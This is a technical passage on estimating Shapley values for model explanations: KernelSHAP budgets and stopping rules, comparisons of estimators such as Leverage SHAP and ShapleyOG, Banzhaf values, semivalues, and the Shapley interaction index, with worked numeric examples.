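An estimate can give accurate Shapley values but a less accurate ranking of the features, or the reverse. Kelodjou and colleagues tested the estimate that uses only 2n coalitions and compared its ranking with the exact one by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a support vector machine on census income, the average R² rounded to 1.0, but tau averaged only 0.7, meaning that roughly 15% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. This was probably because several features had nearly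 equal values. For the same kind of model on dry beans, the average R² was −0.07 but tau was 0.86, so the values were often inaccurate but only about 7% of pairs were in the wrong order.

Ranking features with similar Shapley values takes many evaluations. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√m after m draws, and the errors for two features are independent. Getting their order right with 95% probability takes about 34 draws if their Shapley values differ by 0.2, but about 13,500 if they differ by 0.01. The number of draws needed to identify the top three features therefore depends mainly on the gap between the third and fourth, while the number needed for a full ranking depends on the smallest gap in the list.

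### The cost of one explanation

The SHAP library's default budget for n features is 2n + 2,048 coalition evaluations, which covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With 14 features, the budget is 2,076, about an eighth of the 16,382 coalitions excluding the empty and full ones. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction then takes 207,600 model calls. At a millisecond per call, that is three and a half minutes for one prediction and 58 hours for a thousand. Evaluating all the coalitions would take 27 minutes per prediction and eliminate the error from sampling coalitions.

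Graphics processors make the model calls much faster, but explaining many predictions can still take a long time. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 credit predictions with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows each, which took about 24 hours on one processor. That is just under ten seconds per prediction, at more than 10,000 model calls per second. Repeating the analysis five times to check that the results are stable would take about five days.

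The default budget hardly grows with the number of features, so the number of evaluations per feature falls from 148 with 14 features to 70 with 30, 22 with 100, and less than 5 for an image with 784 pixels.

### A rule for when to stop

Covert and Lee suggest choosing the number of samples while the algorithm runs. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation of any estimate falls below a fraction t of R, the gap between the largest and smallest estimated Shapley values. Since the variance falls as 1/m, the total number of samples can be forecast at any point:

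N = ( σ / (t·R) )²

Here σ is the largest per-sample standard deviation, which is √m times the standard deviation of an estimate after m samples. For KernelSHAP, splitting the draws into groups gives σ. If σ is 0.5, R is 2 and the threshold is 1%, the forecast is (0.5/0.02)², or 625 samples. A threshold of 0.5% would need 2,500.

Covert and Lee checked the forecasts on census predictions, using a threshold of 0.5%, and on two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, using a threshold of 2%. In all three cases, the forecasts clustered more tightly around the true number as samples accumulated. Early forecasts were too high on average, possibly because the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard deviations. Relying on an early forecast is therefore more likely to waste evaluations than to leave the estimate inaccurate.

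The rule fails when all the Shapley values are nearly equal. The estimated range is then mostly noise, which shrinks as fast as the standard deviations do. With ten features of equal Shapley value and independent errors, the largest standard deviation stays at about a third of the range or more, no matter how many samples are drawn. An implementation therefore also needs a maximum budget or an absolute error threshold.

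Estimates that meet a 1% threshold can still rank features incorrectly. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 1% of the range of the Shapley values, and the errors are independent. If 20 features have values spread evenly over that range, neighbouring values are about 5% of the range apart, and their estimates are almost always in the right order. With 100 features, neighbouring values are only about 1% apart, and the estimates for about a quarter of neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order.

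### Estimators at equal budgets

Tens of evaluations per feature are often enough for a small average error. In Musco and Witter's tests on tree models, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP was typically off by 5–15% of the true vector's length with 10n evaluations. With 40n, Witter and colleagues measured average relative squared errors of 0.00088 for the library and 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, or distances of about 3% and 2% of the true vector's length. On bike sharing, the hardest of their eight datasets, the distances were about 5% and 4%.

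These multiples of n don't hold for every model. On the CIFAR-10 photographs in an earlier section, about 33n evaluations still left a relative squared error of 0.25, or a distance of 50%.

The SHAP library's permutation method is the obvious alternative to its KernelSHAP. In Witter and colleagues' comparison at 40n, the permutation method's error was 1.1 to 3.4 times KernelSHAP's on six of the eight datasets. Its error was slightly lower than KernelSHAP's on the real estate dataset and less than half as large on the breast cancer dataset. KernelSHAP is therefore usually the better choice of the two.

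Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators at about 100n evaluations. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error divided by Leverage SHAP's, so a value below 1 means a lower error than Leverage SHAP's.

| Game | Features | Unbiased KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling | Regression MSR with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Real estate | 15 | 82 | 16 | 0.04 |
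| Vision transformer | 16 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 690 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| Independent | 60 | 130 | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| Correlated | 60 | 84 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| NHANES | 79 | 76 | 5.6 | 0.39 |
| Communities | 101 | 48 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank (1.5), ahead of Regression MSR (2.6) and Leverage SHAP (3.25). Regression MSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on the two neural networks, but its error was 4 to 71 times higher on the six tabular games. At this budget, a richer fit is usually worth using, and which one is best depends more on the model's interactions than on the number of features.

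With only a few evaluations per feature, there is too little data to fit trees and then correct them, so Regression MSR with trees is less accurate than KernelSHAP. Witter and colleagues also cite results for ProxySPEX, which fits trees and returns the Shapley values of their strongest interactions without correction. ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about 5n evaluations and less accurate at larger budgets. This trade-off is typical of uncorrected fits, which have less noise but keep their own errors however many coalitions they use.

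ShapleyOG, the Gaussian process method from the previous section, did best in the widest comparison of budgets. The table shows its average rank among seven estimators over 30 runs, as reported by Rundel and colleagues.

| Game | Features | 256 evaluations | 1,024 evaluations | 8,192 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (text) | 14 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 14 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
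| Adult census | 14 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| German credit | 20 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Each of the five largest games | 64–111 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the five largest games, 256 evaluations are only 2.3n to 4n, so choosing coalitions adaptively can explain little of the advantage. With 111 features, for example, the fixed starting set uses 224 evaluations, which leaves only 16 pairs for the algorithm to choose. Most of the gain in these games probably comes from the Gaussian process itself. The other methods ran with the default settings of the shapiq package, so KernelSHAP may have run without pairing, which would make it less accurate than it could be.

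Liu and colleagues also tested EASE-FO, an estimator based on their first-order analysis, on six real-world games. It had the lowest error over most of the budget range. They had no exact values for the games with 50 players, so they compared the estimates with a separate estimate made from 200,000 evaluations (4,000 per player).

The choice of estimator matters much less when the budget is close to 2ⁿ evaluations. With 14 features, 8,192 is half the number of coalitions, so doubling that budget gives the exact answer unless the method keeps repeating coalitions, as textbook KernelSHAP does.

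### Value functions that allow only a few hundred evaluations

Some value functions require training a model for every coalition, for example to measure how much each feature or part of the training data contributes to a model's accuracy. If one training run takes ten minutes, 512 evaluations take three and a half days.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) introduced the predecessor of ShapleyOG for such cases. The method fits a Gaussian process to the values observed so far, then evaluates the coalition with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the joint entropy, or uncertainty, of all the Shapley values. Evaluating a coalition also provides information about similar ones, so the most useful coalition isn't necessarily the one whose own value is most uncertain.

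For a given Gaussian process, the gain depends on which coalitions the algorithm has evaluated, but not on their values. The values still matter because ShaplEIG uses them to re-estimate how strongly each feature affects v. If a feature turns out to have almost no effect, evaluating two coalitions that differ only in that feature provides little more information than evaluating one.

The experiments covered 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players and up to 512 evaluations. The tasks included feature importance for TabPFN (a pretrained model for tables), the value of parts of a training set, the importance of hyperparameters, and explanations of single predictions. In most tasks, ShaplEIG was more accurate than KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and Regression MSR at every budget. In the others, a competitor was only slightly ahead, and only over short ranges of budgets. All four competitors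 used paired sampling, so their lower accuracy wasn't due to a lack of it.

Rundel and colleagues also kept the Gaussian process and changed only how the algorithm chose coalitions. Choosing at random was often much worse than choosing by expected information gain. Leverage sampling sometimes came close but was consistently less accurate. Always choosing the coalition with the most uncertain value was often worse than choosing at random.

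ShapleyOG is now the better implementation of this idea. Over 15 games with budgets of up to 2,048, its error averaged 1.03 times ShaplEIG's (range 0.53 to 1.48), and its own computation was 233 to 1,634 times faster. In small games, ShaplEIG updates its estimates of the features' effects after every evaluation, so it must wait for each result before choosing the next coalition. ShapleyOG updates them only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, so in principle it could choose all the pairs up to the next update in advance and evaluate them in parallel. Leverage SHAP never has to wait for results, which may matter more than the number of evaluations if many machines are available.

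### How stable are rankings and top features?

With few evaluations, KernelSHAP can rank features almost at random. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.16 between repeated runs with 25 to 200 samples on text classifiers. The rankings were less stable for long texts and more stable with larger samples. If each word is a feature, the regression needs at least 199 distinct coalitions to have a unique solution for a 200-word text.

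With fewer features, the most important ones are easier to identify, but they can still change between runs. Kelodjou and colleagues selected four features in each of 20 runs on the dry beans dataset, which has 16 features. With a budget of 200, only 74% of the features selected at least once appeared in every run. They present this as the result for one input, but it may be an average over several, because sets of exactly four features cannot produce 74%.

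Hwang and colleagues give an example where two runs had no top-three features in common, even though the model was confident in its prediction. A transformer network had rejected a loan application in the German credit data. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. With 16 features, the budget of 1,024 covered less than 2% of the coalitions. The background rows also changed between runs, so both sources of error may have contributed.

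A stable explanation of one model may not hold for the next version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the order of all 435 pairs of features in one setting. Noise in KernelSHAP made 11% of the pairs unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 separately trained neural networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. More evaluations cannot reduce that disagreement, because the networks use the features differently.

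Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on their two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, but less on the two with about 45,000. One plausible reason is that models trained on more data resemble each other more closely, while a background of 100 rows introduces noise whatever the size of the training set.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets, where the attributions hardly changed between runs. Its stability scores depended little on the number of runs, except that with five runs, the features of one dataset looked more clearly separated than they were.

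### A procedure for choosing the budget

The following steps apply to black-box models. Linear models and many tree ensembles have exact algorithms that make sampling unnecessary.

1. Choose the background dataset, and set the SHAP library to return all n features instead of the default ten.
2. Multiply 2ⁿ by the number of background rows and the time per model call. If the result is affordable, evaluate every coalition and go to step 7.
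3. Otherwise, choose an estimator. Leverage SHAP is a good default. With a budget near 100n, consider OddSHAP for tabular models and Regression MSR for neural networks. If an evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more, consider ShapleyOG. With 100 background rows, a model that takes a millisecond per call already reaches that limit unless it processes the rows in parallel.
4. Run the estimator ten times with 10n evaluations each, using the same background and different random seeds. Average the ten estimates.
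5. Decide which comparison matters, such as the third feature against the fourth. Find the average gap between the two and the standard deviation of that gap across runs.
6. To make the gap at least two standard deviations wide, plan for a total of 10n · (2 · standard deviation / gap)² evaluations. If this is close to 2ⁿ, evaluate every coalition instead. If it is unaffordable, report the two features as tied or combine related features into groups.
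7. Repeat the calculation with a new sample of background rows, unless the rows are themselves the intended comparison group.

Suppose a model has 14 features, and the gap between the third and fourth has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs of 140 evaluations. If the average gap is 0.03, the plan requires 560 evaluations, fewer than the 1,400 already made. If it is 0.01, 5,040 are needed. If it is 0.005, 20,160 are needed, which is more than the number of coalitions, so exact computation takes fewer evaluations.

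These forecasts are rough. With ten runs and normally distributed errors, the number of evaluations needed could be anywhere from half to more than three times the forecast. With five runs, it could be eight times the forecast. The gap is also an estimate, so steps 5 and 6 are worth repeating as more results come in.

Users should also check that different seeds produce different coalitions. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's coalition seed had no effect in their setup when the budget covered only some of the coalitions. If ten runs use the same coalitions, their results will agree perfectly however large the sampling error is.

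## Can the same regression estimate Banzhaf values, semivalues and interactions?

Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight. Banzhaf values, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 as a measure of voting power, give every coalition the same weight. Feature i can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is

θᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

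In the three-feature game, feature 1 adds 6 to the empty coalition, 12 to {2}, 6 to {3} and 15 to {2, 3}, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 9.75. The Banzhaf values of features 2 and 3 are 6.75 and 0.75. The three values sum to 17.25, although the output rises by 18 from the empty coalition to the full one.

The missing 0.75 comes from the three-way interaction. Suppose a game is worth 1 when all t members of a set are present and 0 otherwise. A member changes the value only if the other t − 1 are present, which is true of one coalition in 2ᵗ⁻¹. Two members therefore get 1/2 each, which sums to 1, but three get 1/4 each, which sums to 3/4. If an output of 1 requires ten features, their Banzhaf values sum to only about 0.02.

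Banzhaf values instead satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's Banzhaf value is the sum of their separate Banzhaf values. Merging features 1 and 2 gives a Banzhaf value of 16.5, which is 9.75 + 6.75. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 16.5, but the separate Shapley values sum to 17.

### The unweighted regression

Banzhaf values are the coefficients of an ordinary least squares regression over all 2ⁿ coalitions, with equal weights and no efficiency constraint. Each coalition's row has +1/2 for each present feature and −1/2 for each missing one. Any two features have the same sign in half of the coalitions and opposite signs in the other half, so their products cancel and the Gram matrix is 2ⁿ⁻² · I. Each coefficient therefore depends only on its own feature's column and equals the average of v over the coalitions that contain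 the feature, minus the average over those that do not. For feature 1, these averages are 11.25 and 1.5.

KernelSHAP's additive function has to match v at the empty and full coalitions, but the one fitted for Banzhaf values does not. With an intercept equal to the average of v over all eight coalitions, it gives −2.25 for the empty coalition and 15 for the full one. The difference, 17.25, is the sum of the Banzhaf values.

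Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, present this regression as new for arbitrary value functions. But Faigle and Grabisch credit it to Hammer and Holzman, and so do Witter and colleagues in their later paper on Regression MSR. The new part is solving it from a sample, as KernelSHAP does for Shapley values. The Kernel Banzhaf algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw m/2 coalitions by flipping a fair coin for each feature.
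2. Add their complements and evaluate v on all m coalitions.
3. Fit the values by ordinary least squares, using the entries of ±1/2 and no intercept.

Uniform draws are the right choice here because every row has the same length, so all coalitions have the same leverage score, n/2ⁿ. Most coalitions contain about half the features. With ten features, 25% of the draws have five present, compared with 7% in KernelSHAP. Only 2% have one present or one missing, compared with 39% in KernelSHAP. With 100 features, about 96% of the draws have between 40 and 60 present. Banzhaf values for a model with many inputs therefore mostly describe how the model behaves when about half its inputs are missing.

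Pairing matters even more than it does in KernelSHAP, because the regression has no intercept. The rows for a coalition and its complement are opposites, so a constant added to v cancels within each pair. Without pairing, the average level of the output adds to the error. In the three-feature game, the expected squared error is about 3.4/m with pairing and 535/m without it. Adding an intercept to the unpaired version would lower its error to 47/m.

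### The guarantee and the experiments

Liu, Witter and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee as for Leverage SHAP. For a tolerance ε, a number of evaluations of the same order ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ ε·γ·‖θ‖²

where γ is now the squared error left by the best fit, divided by the sum of its squared fitted values.

This estimator's guarantee depends on the size of the Banzhaf values, while guarantees for earlier estimators depend on the largest value of v(S)². The paper counts this as an advantage, but it is smaller than it looks because γ‖θ‖² is four times the average squared error of the fit, which includes the level of the output when there is no intercept. The median γ in the experiments was about 100, which makes the bound very loose, since it doesn't account for the cancellation from pairing.

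The measured errors were far lower. The main experiments compared Kernel Banzhaf with two sampling methods on boosted trees, for which an exact algorithm exists, using 20n evaluations. Monte Carlo sampling estimates each feature separately from its marginal contributions. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) takes the average of v over the sampled coalitions with the feature and subtracts the average over those without it. The table shows median relative squared errors over 50 runs. The last column gives MSR's predicted error for an exactly additive model, about (n − 1)/m.

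| Dataset | Features | Monte Carlo | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf | MSR if the model were additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 | 0.044 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 | 0.046 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 | 0.047 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 | 0.048 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0000 | 0.049 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |
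| Communities | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 | 0.050 |
| Android malware | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 | 0.050 |

Except on NHANES, where its error rounds to zero, Kernel Banzhaf's error was 13 to 29 times lower than Monte Carlo sampling's and 43 to 107 times lower than MSR's. MSR's error is close to what it would be for an additive model (last two columns), so nearly all of it comes from the additive part of v. A regression fits that part exactly, which may explain Kernel Banzhaf's lower error. Neural networks on the smaller datasets gave similar results. Kernel Banzhaf also ranked the top 20% of features most accurately, especially on the datasets with many features.

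In another test, Liu, Witter and colleagues added independent normal noise to every v(S). Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, but its unpaired version and MSR caught up as the noise grew. This is expected because noise with variance σ² adds about 4nσ²/m to the expected squared error of all three, and at high noise levels this term outweighs the others. Monte Carlo sampling did worst at every level. It subtracts one noisy value from another, as they point out, but a bigger reason is that each of its evaluations helps estimate only one feature's value.

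### Semivalues between the extremes

Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues, which weight a marginal contribution according to the size of the coalition that the feature joins:

value of i = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ω(s) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The weights of all these coalitions sum to 1. Probabilistic values are a wider class, in which the weight may also depend on which features S contains. (Usage varies. Li and Yu, whose estimators come next, call the size-dependent values probabilistic and reserve "semivalue" for those that arise from random inclusion, as in the following table.)

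In the three-feature game, feature 1 adds 6 on its own, another 6 if feature 2 is present, and 3 more if features 2 and 3 are both present. If each of the other features is present independently with probability t, feature 1 adds 6 + 6t + 3t² on average.

| Inclusion probability t | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 7.32 | 4.32 | 0.12 | 11.76 |
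| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 9.75 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 17.25 |
| 0.8 | 12.72 | 9.72 | 1.92 | 24.36 |
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| Average over all t (Shapley) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 18 |

Each fixed t gives a weighted Banzhaf value. Beta Shapley values average over t with a beta distribution, which can favour small or large coalitions. These alternatives are common in data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. No single choice of weights is best for every data valuation task, so practitioners may want to compare several.

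### Recovering the level from a feature that does nothing

Every semivalue has a regression whose weights are known in advance, but the regression determines only the differences between features. The difference between the values of features i and j depends on how v changes when one replaces the other in a coalition. A replacement in a coalition of size s has weight ω(s − 1) + ω(s) in that difference. An unconstrained regression that gives every coalition of size s this weight has coefficients equal to the semivalues plus one unknown number, the same for all features. For the Shapley value, these weights are proportional to the Shapley kernel. With three features, Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same weights, which is why the Shapley values (10, 7, 1) and the Banzhaf values (9.75, 6.75, 0.75) differ by 0.25 in every entry.

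For Shapley values, the efficiency constraint determines the missing number, but other semivalues have no known sum. Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, solve this by adding a feature that never changes v. This feature's semivalue must be zero, so its coefficient equals the missing number. Subtracting that number from the other coefficients gives the other features' semivalues. In this larger regression, a coalition of size s has weight ω(s − 1), where the extra feature counts toward s.

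For the Banzhaf values of the three-feature game, every weight is 1/4. The extra feature brings the number of features to four. Excluding the coalition of all four, the values of the coalitions that contain feature 1 sum to 72, and the values of those that contain the extra feature sum to 33. The Banzhaf value of feature 1 is a quarter of the difference, or 9.75.

Li and Yu's estimator, GELS (Generic Estimator based on Least Squares), uses the exact solution of this regression and estimates only the sums in it from random coalitions, as unbiased KernelSHAP does, rather than fitting the regression to a sample. With paired sampling, the Shapley version of GELS is identical to paired unbiased KernelSHAP. If v is bounded, GELS needs on the order of n·log n evaluations to reach a fixed accuracy for Banzhaf values and many Beta Shapley values. The earlier general method, which sampled marginal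 contributions one feature at a time, had a bound on the order of n²·log n. Users who need only a ranking can leave out the extra feature, because this shifts every value by the same amount and doesn't change the order.

The regression's squared error can also be used to train a neural network. Li and Yu trained one this way to predict values for new training examples, without needing any exact values to learn from.

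### Many semivalues from one sample

To compare several semivalues, one could draw a single sample and reweight it for each, but the estimates can be very inaccurate for semivalues the sample doesn't suit. With 24 players, a marginal contribution to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/24 in the Shapley value and 1/2²³ in the Banzhaf value. Reweighting a Banzhaf sample for the Shapley value would multiply such a contribution by about 350,000 in the rare cases when it appears.

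Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoid these factors by storing averages that don't depend on the semivalue. For each feature and coalition size, their OFA method keeps one average of v over the sampled coalitions that contain the feature and another over those that don't. Any semivalue is then a weighted sum of differences between these averages, with weights that sum to 1. OFA evaluates all 2n + 2 coalitions of sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n, and samples coalitions of other sizes at random.

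The first version, OFA-A, estimates all semivalues at once and draws size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), the intermediate distribution from the section on guarantees. Li and Yu prove that it needs on the order of n·log n evaluations for a fixed accuracy, both on average over all choices of weights and for every Beta Shapley value whose two parameters are at least 1, including the Shapley value. For weighted Banzhaf values, the bound is larger by a factor of √n. With 100 features, sizes 40 to 60 carry about 96% of the weight in a Banzhaf value but receive about 16% of OFA-A's random draws. The second version, OFA-S, removes this disadvantage by choosing the size probabilities for one particular semivalue.

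The experiments on a small image classifier trained on 24 examples agreed with these rates. But OFA lacks KernelSHAP's main advantage, which is that it is exact for additive models. The analysis by Liu, Lee and colleagues helps to show why. Averages like OFA's implicitly subtract a function that depends only on coalition size and on whether the feature being estimated is present. The effects of all the other features remain as noise, which causes sampling error even for an additive model.

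### Why the direct extension loses accuracy

The Kernel Banzhaf paper also extends its sampled regression to every semivalue. The coefficients x₁, …, xₙ of the extended regression need a correction at the end:

value of i = xᵢ + b · (x₁ + … + xₙ)

The number b depends only on n and the weights ω, and is zero for Banzhaf values. For other semivalues, the correction adds b times the sum to every feature's estimate, so an error in the sum affects all the estimates. The paper's error bound therefore contains a factor of (1 + nb)³. For the Shapley value, this factor is about 320 with ten features and over 900,000 with 100. The bound is a worst case, but Liu, Witter and colleagues say initial experiments also suggest a loss of accuracy.

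Witter and colleagues report that regression methods for general semivalues have failed to outperform plain Monte Carlo sampling, and they say a key reason is that these methods must estimate the sum of the values. KernelSHAP avoids this problem because Shapley values always sum to v(N) − v(∅).

Regression MSR, which corrects a fitted function by sampling, doesn't need a special regression for each semivalue, only a function whose semivalues are easy to compute. An additive function is the simplest choice, because a feature's coefficient is its semivalue whatever the weights. Trees required a new algorithm, because existing ones relied on the fact that dropping irrelevant features leaves Shapley and Banzhaf values unchanged, which is not true of all semivalues. With trees, the average error was up to 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator.

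EASE, the estimator of Liu, Lee and colleagues, has the same two-part form but uses a pilot sample to choose the probability of drawing each coalition size. It then draws new coalitions for the final estimate. For semivalues other than Shapley and Banzhaf, methods like these are better than direct regression.

### The Shapley interaction index

Semivalues assign numbers to single features, so they cannot show which features work together. For two features i and j, the interaction in the presence of a coalition S is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each alone:

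v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The number is positive when the two are worth more together than separately, and negative when they overlap. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages it over all coalitions S without i and j, with weights s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!. As with Shapley values, every coalition size has the same total weight.

In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 have an interaction of 15 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 6 without feature 3 and 18 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 9 with it, so their index is 7.5. The other two pairs each have interactions of 0 and 3, which average 1.5. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that the index, like Shapley values, can also be computed by including each of the other features with probability t and averaging over t. For features 1 and 2, the index is the average of 6 + 3t.

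The index also generalises to larger sets. Its distinctive axiom is recursive. For a pair, it requires the interaction to equal the Shapley value of the merged feature, minus each feature's Shapley value in the game without the other. Here that gives 16.5 − 6 − 3 = 7.5, as before.

Each Shapley value already contains half of every pair interaction that involves its feature, so adding these interactions to the Shapley values would count them twice. Subtracting the halves leaves (5.5, 2.5, −0.5) for the single features. These values and the pair interactions of 7.5, 1.5 and 1.5 sum to 18. This combined list is called the 2-SII, and the k-SII generalizes it to interactions of up to k features.

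A single feature's number in the 2-SII can be negative even when adding that feature never lowers the output. Feature 3, for example, gets −0.5. The negative number compensates for the three-way interaction, which the 2-SII can represent only through pairs.

### Fitting one order at a time

Adding a term for every pair to KernelSHAP's regression gives coefficients that match the 2-SII in the three-feature game, but generally not in games with more features. For example, suppose a model with four features outputs 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is 1/3, but the extended regression gives 0.3. A regression that fits all orders together can distort the pair coefficients to reduce errors elsewhere, so the link between the index and least squares remained an open problem for years.

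Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, solved it for pairs by fitting one order at a time:

1. Estimate the Shapley values with KernelSHAP and subtract the additive function from v.
2. Fit the remaining errors with one coefficient per pair. A pair contributes −1/2 times its coefficient to each coalition that contains exactly one of its two members, and nothing to the others.

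Step 2 uses weights of 1/C(n − 4, s − 2) for coalition sizes s from 2 to n − 2, and a very large weight for sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n. The proof requires at least four features and lets this large weight go to infinity.

The three-feature game is too small for the theorem to apply, but equal weights happen to work. The additive fit has errors of −4 at {1} and −5 at {2, 3}. A pair contributes equally to a coalition and its complement, so the best fit to both errors is their average, −4.5. The coefficients of the two pairs that contain feature 1 must therefore sum to 9. The corresponding sums for features 2 and 3 are 9 and 3, so the only solution is 7.5 for {1, 2} and 1.5 for each of the other two pairs.

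No choice of coefficients matches both −4 and −5, so, unlike in KernelSHAP, the large weight can't be replaced with an exact constraint.

For interactions among three or more features, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues checked their conjecture numerically but couldn't prove it. The regression alone no longer weights the smallest and largest coalitions correctly, so the algorithm calculates their contribution directly from the definition of the index. The number of features must be at least twice the order of the interactions.

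The KernelSHAP-IQ paper also tests a simpler variant, inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits all orders in one regression with the Shapley kernel. This variant doesn't converge to the Shapley interaction index, but in the paper's tests its single-feature coefficients still converged to the Shapley values. For fits up to pairs, the later PolySHAP theorem explains this, because the fitted polynomial has the same Shapley values as v.

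### Faith-Shap: a different index

*Faith-Shap* (2022) uses a regression to define a new interaction index, rather than to compute the existing one. One chooses a maximum order, fits the best-fitting polynomial with interactions up to that order, and takes its coefficients as the attributions. The paper proves that this index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-player property and efficiency with only one set of weights, the Shapley kernel with infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions. With a maximum order of 1, the result is the Shapley values.

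In the four-feature example, the 0.3 from the extended regression is the Faith-Shap interaction of order 2. The Faith-Shap polynomial fits slightly better than the 2-SII polynomial, with a weighted squared error of 0.138 instead of 0.146. For pairs, the inconsistent variant of KernelSHAP-IQ fits the same polynomials with the same weights, so its coefficients converge to the Faith-Shap interactions.

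The drawback of Faith-Shap is that its coefficients depend on the maximum order. Allowing three-way terms in the four-feature example changes each pair's Faith-Shap interaction from 0.3 to −0.2, while its Shapley interaction index stays at 1/3. The pair's k-SII value also changes, to −1/6, but by a fixed formula that subtracts half of each three-way index involving the pair from the pair's own index. Faith-Shap is the natural choice for getting the most accurate polynomial of a given order, but the Shapley interaction index is better for comparing a pair's score across explanations of different orders.

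### How well KernelSHAP-IQ works, and what pairs cost

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues compared both variants with three sampling methods. Permutation sampling uses each evaluation to update only a few interactions, while SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ update all of them. SVARM-IQ also keeps separate averages by coalition size and by which members of the interaction are present. The tests covered tabular, text and image models with 8 to 16 features, where evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions gave exact values, and synthetic games with 20 and 40 players.

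On bike rentals and California housing, both variants clearly beat all three sampling methods. On a language model that classifies film reviews, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were about equally good for pairwise interactions, and KernelSHAP-IQ was better for three-way interactions. The inconsistent variant did particularly well at small budgets, especially in games with many players, but its lack of convergence mattered at larger budgets.

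In one film review, the word "forget" alone pushed the prediction towards negative, but its interaction with "never" pushed it strongly towards positive. For a house in San Francisco, longitude and latitude both had positive Shapley values. In the 2-SII, latitude's own contribution was close to zero and most of the credit went to its interaction with longitude, which makes sense because only the two together identify the location.

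Estimating interactions between pairs of features takes many evaluations, however. A model with 14 features has 91 pairs, one with 30 has 435 and one with 100 has 4,950. Evaluating each coalition together with its complement does not reduce the number of evaluations needed to fit the pair coefficients, because both constrain the same sum. With n features, a unique solution therefore takes at least n(n − 1) paired evaluations, which is 182, 870 and 9,900 for these models. The SHAP library's default number of evaluations would be enough for 30 features but not for 100. An accurate estimate needs more than the minimum, and KernelSHAP-IQ has a further source of error because it fits the pair coefficients to the residuals left by the estimated Shapley values, which contain any errors in those values.

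An R² weighted by the Shapley kernel measures how much of v the chosen order explains, which is useful to check before interpreting hundreds of interactions. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which attributes a machine-learning system's performance to its hyperparameters, uses this measure. In its experiments, low orders were mostly enough for a very high R², although higher-order interactions were present. In the three-feature game, R² rises from 0.35 for the additive fit to 0.99 when pairwise interactions are added.

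Fitting decision trees to the sampled values of v avoids a regression with a separate coefficient for every pair of features, which can mean thousands of coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives closed formulas for both kinds of interaction in a decision tree. A leaf contributes to a coalition's value only if certain features are present and certain others are missing. The formulas need only the number of features in each of these two groups and how many in each group belong to the interaction. Adding up the leaves' contributions gives the interactions for the trees. As with Shapley values, the result is only as accurate as the trees unless a second step corrects the trees' errors.
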